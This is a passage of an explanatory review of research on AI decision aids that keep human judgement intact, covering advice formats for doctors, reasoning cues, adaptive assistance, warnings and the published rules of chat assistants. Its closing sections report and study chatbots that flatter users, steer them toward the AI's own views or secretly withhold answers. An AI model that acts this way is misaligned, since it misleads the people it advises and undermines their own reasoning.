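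| Advice | Doctors chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. None of the formats differed significantly from having no advice, although the single recommendation came close.

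Doctors who saw one recommendation did much better than the recommendation, apparently because they used it as a starting point. When it was poor, they chose a dose of fluid or drug slightly different from the one recommended 39 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for unaided doctors. The gap between the groups could be due to chance, but these slightly different doses were optimal far more often than doses further from the recommendation. A few doctors wrote that the advice had made them think harder, and one felt that "someone else was watching over me".

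Doctors also copied some bad advice. Those who saw a recommendation chose exactly that treatment 27 percent of the time, while unaided doctors chose it 8 percent of the time, and the increase was not significantly larger when the recommendation was good. Lists of treatments to avoid could also mislead doctors. When the list was poor, doctors who saw it chose a treatment on it 4 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent without advice.

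Sivaraman and colleagues chose complex cases, so their experiment cannot show which format works best in routine cases, where the advice is usually good. In records of 6,928 earlier patients, the AI's recommendations looked better than the doctors' decisions overall, but not in most kinds of complex case. The experiment does show that a less prescriptive format may not improve judgement. Exploring evidence without a recommendation also did not make Benk and Miller's participants more accurate.

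Another approach gives people information at different points in their reasoning. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) calls each piece a "reasoning cue". The researchers built eight cues for sepsis care, including unusual features of the patient, what other doctors did in similar cases and how risky a chosen plan would be. They interviewed six intensive care teams and listened to 25 physicians think aloud while using the cues.

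Some cues helped doctors resolve contradictory signs or consider alternatives, while others led them to prefer a particular plan. Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that cues are most useful when they add something the doctor does not already know and address the question the doctor is working on. This could explain why an alert about an obviously sick patient is a nuisance, even when it is correct. The study explains how cues affect doctors' reasoning, but showing that they improve treatment would require comparing outcomes, as in the experiment on advice formats.

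A system can also show evidence for and against each claim. Chang, Srinivasan and Palani (2026), in *Criticality*, built a tool that divides an AI's reasoning into parts the user can edit, such as its assumptions and the likely consequences. For each claim, the tool finds passages in the user's documents and labels them as supporting, contradicting or neutral. A manager who reads that a product will sell well can then go straight to any passage that contradicts this.

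Thirteen people completed one task with Criticality and another with ChatGPT 5 Pro. Raters who did not know which tool each person had used gave higher marks to the written justifications produced with Criticality. But a better justification does not guarantee a better decision, and Criticality changed too many things at once to isolate the effect of the contradictory evidence. Its labels also come from an AI, so people may rely on them too much.

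Designs that ask questions instead of giving answers may also face a practical obstacle. In preliminary interviews by Chang and colleagues, four of the five professionals preferred a concrete suggestion for improving the reasoning to a question about it.

### Teaching a strategy

Someone who learns a good strategy for making decisions may not need advice on each case. In *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022) used AI to find such strategies and turn them into written instructions. They treated a decision as a series of steps in which a person can look up one more fact at a small cost. A program searched for the sequence of steps that best balanced the quality of the final choice against the cost of looking things up. Another program translated the result into plain language.

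The first experiment tested whether people could follow such instructions. Forty-two people had to reveal hidden numbers in the right order, using either written steps or a flowchart. With the written steps, 85 percent of their clicks followed the strategy, compared with 69 percent with the flowchart, and they finished in 21 seconds instead of 32. In a second experiment, the automatically written instructions helped people plan a cheaper road trip and choose a cheaper mortgage.

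These instructions stay on the screen, so the improvement does not show that people learned to decide without them. Becker and colleagues describe related tutoring programs that come closer to teaching people to do so. In one, people received praise for each good planning step and had to wait after a bad one. They later planned better in a different task.

Someone who is taught a strategy does more of the work than someone who is given an answer, and can examine the strategy before using it. But the strategy is still built around its designer's goal. Instructions for finding the cheapest mortgage could mislead someone who would pay extra for predictable payments. Teaching everyone the same strategy could also spread its mistakes as effectively as giving everyone the same advice.

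### Adapting the help to the person

The best design may differ from person to person. Dreyfuss and Hoong found that men gained nearly four times as much as women from AI assistance. Using each specialist's past decisions, they estimated that about 45 percent of specialists would do better with a different cut-off, and that personal cut-offs would raise accuracy by another 2.5 percentage points. They have not yet tested this prediction.

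Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, reported in 2026 that Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had tested a system that adapts while people use it. For each case, the system chooses whether to show a recommendation, show part of an explanation or withhold the answer, based on the person's skill, how much they enjoy thinking and how confident the AI is. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns which lead to the best results.

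The researchers asked 316 people in one experiment and 964 in another to choose suitable exercise for imaginary patients. In both experiments, people made more accurate decisions with the version that aimed for accuracy than with an AI that always gave a recommendation and an explanation. In many cases, the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

Someone has to decide what such a system should aim for. The researchers also built a version that aimed to help people learn, which may mean withholding a correct answer now so that the person improves later. That could suit a medical student practising on imaginary patients, but a real patient would suffer from any resulting mistake. If the system adapts secretly, people cannot tell whether it withheld an answer because the case was easy, because the AI was unsure or to teach them. They would keep more of the decision if the system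 told them its aim and let them ask for the answer.

### Warnings, separate roles and friction

Buijsman and colleagues doubt that explanations can solve the problem at present, because people given common types of explanation have generally been no better at rejecting wrong answers. They propose changing the situation in which people use the AI, starting with warnings that it may be about to fail. A program can compare a new case with the AI's training data and warn the user if the case is unusual. It can also point out relevant facts that the AI doesn't take into account. For example, NarxCare's opioid-risk score may count painkillers that someone bought for a pet. A note that a vet prescribed them would give the doctor a reason to doubt the score.

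Warnings about unusual cases become less useful as they flag more ordinary ones. Suppose an AI is right on 92 percent of 900 ordinary loans and 60 percent of 100 unusual ones, while Nora alone is right on 75 percent of either kind. If she always follows the AI, she gets 888 of the 1,000 loans right. If warnings lead her to decide the unusual ones herself, she gets 903 right. But if warnings also appear on 200 ordinary loans and she decides those herself, she gets only 869 right, fewer than with no warnings.

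Buijsman and colleagues next propose giving people and AI separate tasks, because people are bad at watching for rare mistakes. They cite a study in which consultants solved problems 23 percent less well when a language model wrote the first draft of their report. They contrast it with Dembrower and colleagues' study of breast cancer screening, in which one radiologist and an AI examined the images independently. If either flagged possible cancer, the patient had further tests. This arrangement found more cancers than the usual pair of radiologists and took less work.

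Separate roles protect the radiologist's skill and keep her reading independent, but they do not preserve her authority, because the AI can send a patient for tests when she sees no reason to. Referring everyone flagged by either reader can also increase false alarms. If each wrongly flags 3 percent of healthy women, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they wrongly flag almost 6 percent.

When people and AI have to share a task, Buijsman and colleagues recommend regular practice without the AI, much as pilots have to keep up their skills. To protect people's values, they propose "positive friction", small obstacles that make users stop and consider what matters to them. A hiring program might ask a manager to write down her priorities before it ranks the applicants, so that she could notice if her choices drift from them. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct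 evidence so far for the warnings, the practice sessions or the friction. Friction also takes time in every case, even when the advice was right and the person would have endorsed it anyway.

### Written rules for chat assistants

Most of these designs depend on knowing the type of decision in advance and being able to rearrange the screen. A general chatbot may be asked about a mortgage, a divorce or an election, so its developers rely largely on training it to follow general rules. Two of the largest developers have published their rules.

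Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to protect users' ability to reason for themselves. Claude should offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. One reason is that a model nudging millions of people in the same direction can affect society more than any individual adviser can. If Claude would not want to disclose how it is influencing someone, the constitution treats that as a warning sign of manipulation. It accepts people relying on Claude if they would endorse doing so on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it.

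OpenAI's Model Spec, its guidelines for how its models should behave, forbids the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, even indirectly by emphasising some facts and leaving out others. Both companies also tell their models not to flatter people, and the Model Spec adds that the assistant should not change its position just to agree with the user.

Giving useful advice can conflict with leaving the judgement to the user. Suppose Omar tells a chatbot that he plans to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. If it praises the plan, it may be flattering him, and if it argues against the plan, it may push him towards its own view of risk. The usual solution is to be firm about the facts and leave the values to him. The chatbot can tell him that many new restaurants fail and that he could lose everything, then ask how much that would matter to him. But which facts it mentions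 first can still steer him, and if he asks what it would do, refusing to answer may be unhelpful.

In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues tested whether models follow their developers' published rules, using AI models to write the questions and grade the answers. They found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent across 16 models from six developers and more than 100 rules. The rules covered many kinds of behaviour, so this figure does not show how well models follow the ones about influence. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations is closer to that question, but it measured risks to users' autonomy, not whether Claude had followed its constitution. It also found that users tended to approve of the riskier conversations, which suggests that training a model to please users could work against the written rules.

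A proper test should measure flattery and steering separately. Suppose researchers ask a chatbot 200 times whether to accept the same job offer, and in 100 of the questions they say that the user wants to accept. If the chatbot recommends accepting in 80 of those and in 40 of the others, its advice depends heavily on what people want to hear. If it recommends accepting all 200 times, it flatters nobody but pushes everyone in the same direction. A chatbot can also do some of both, as may have happened in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, where a sycophantic chatbot still narrowed people's disagreements.
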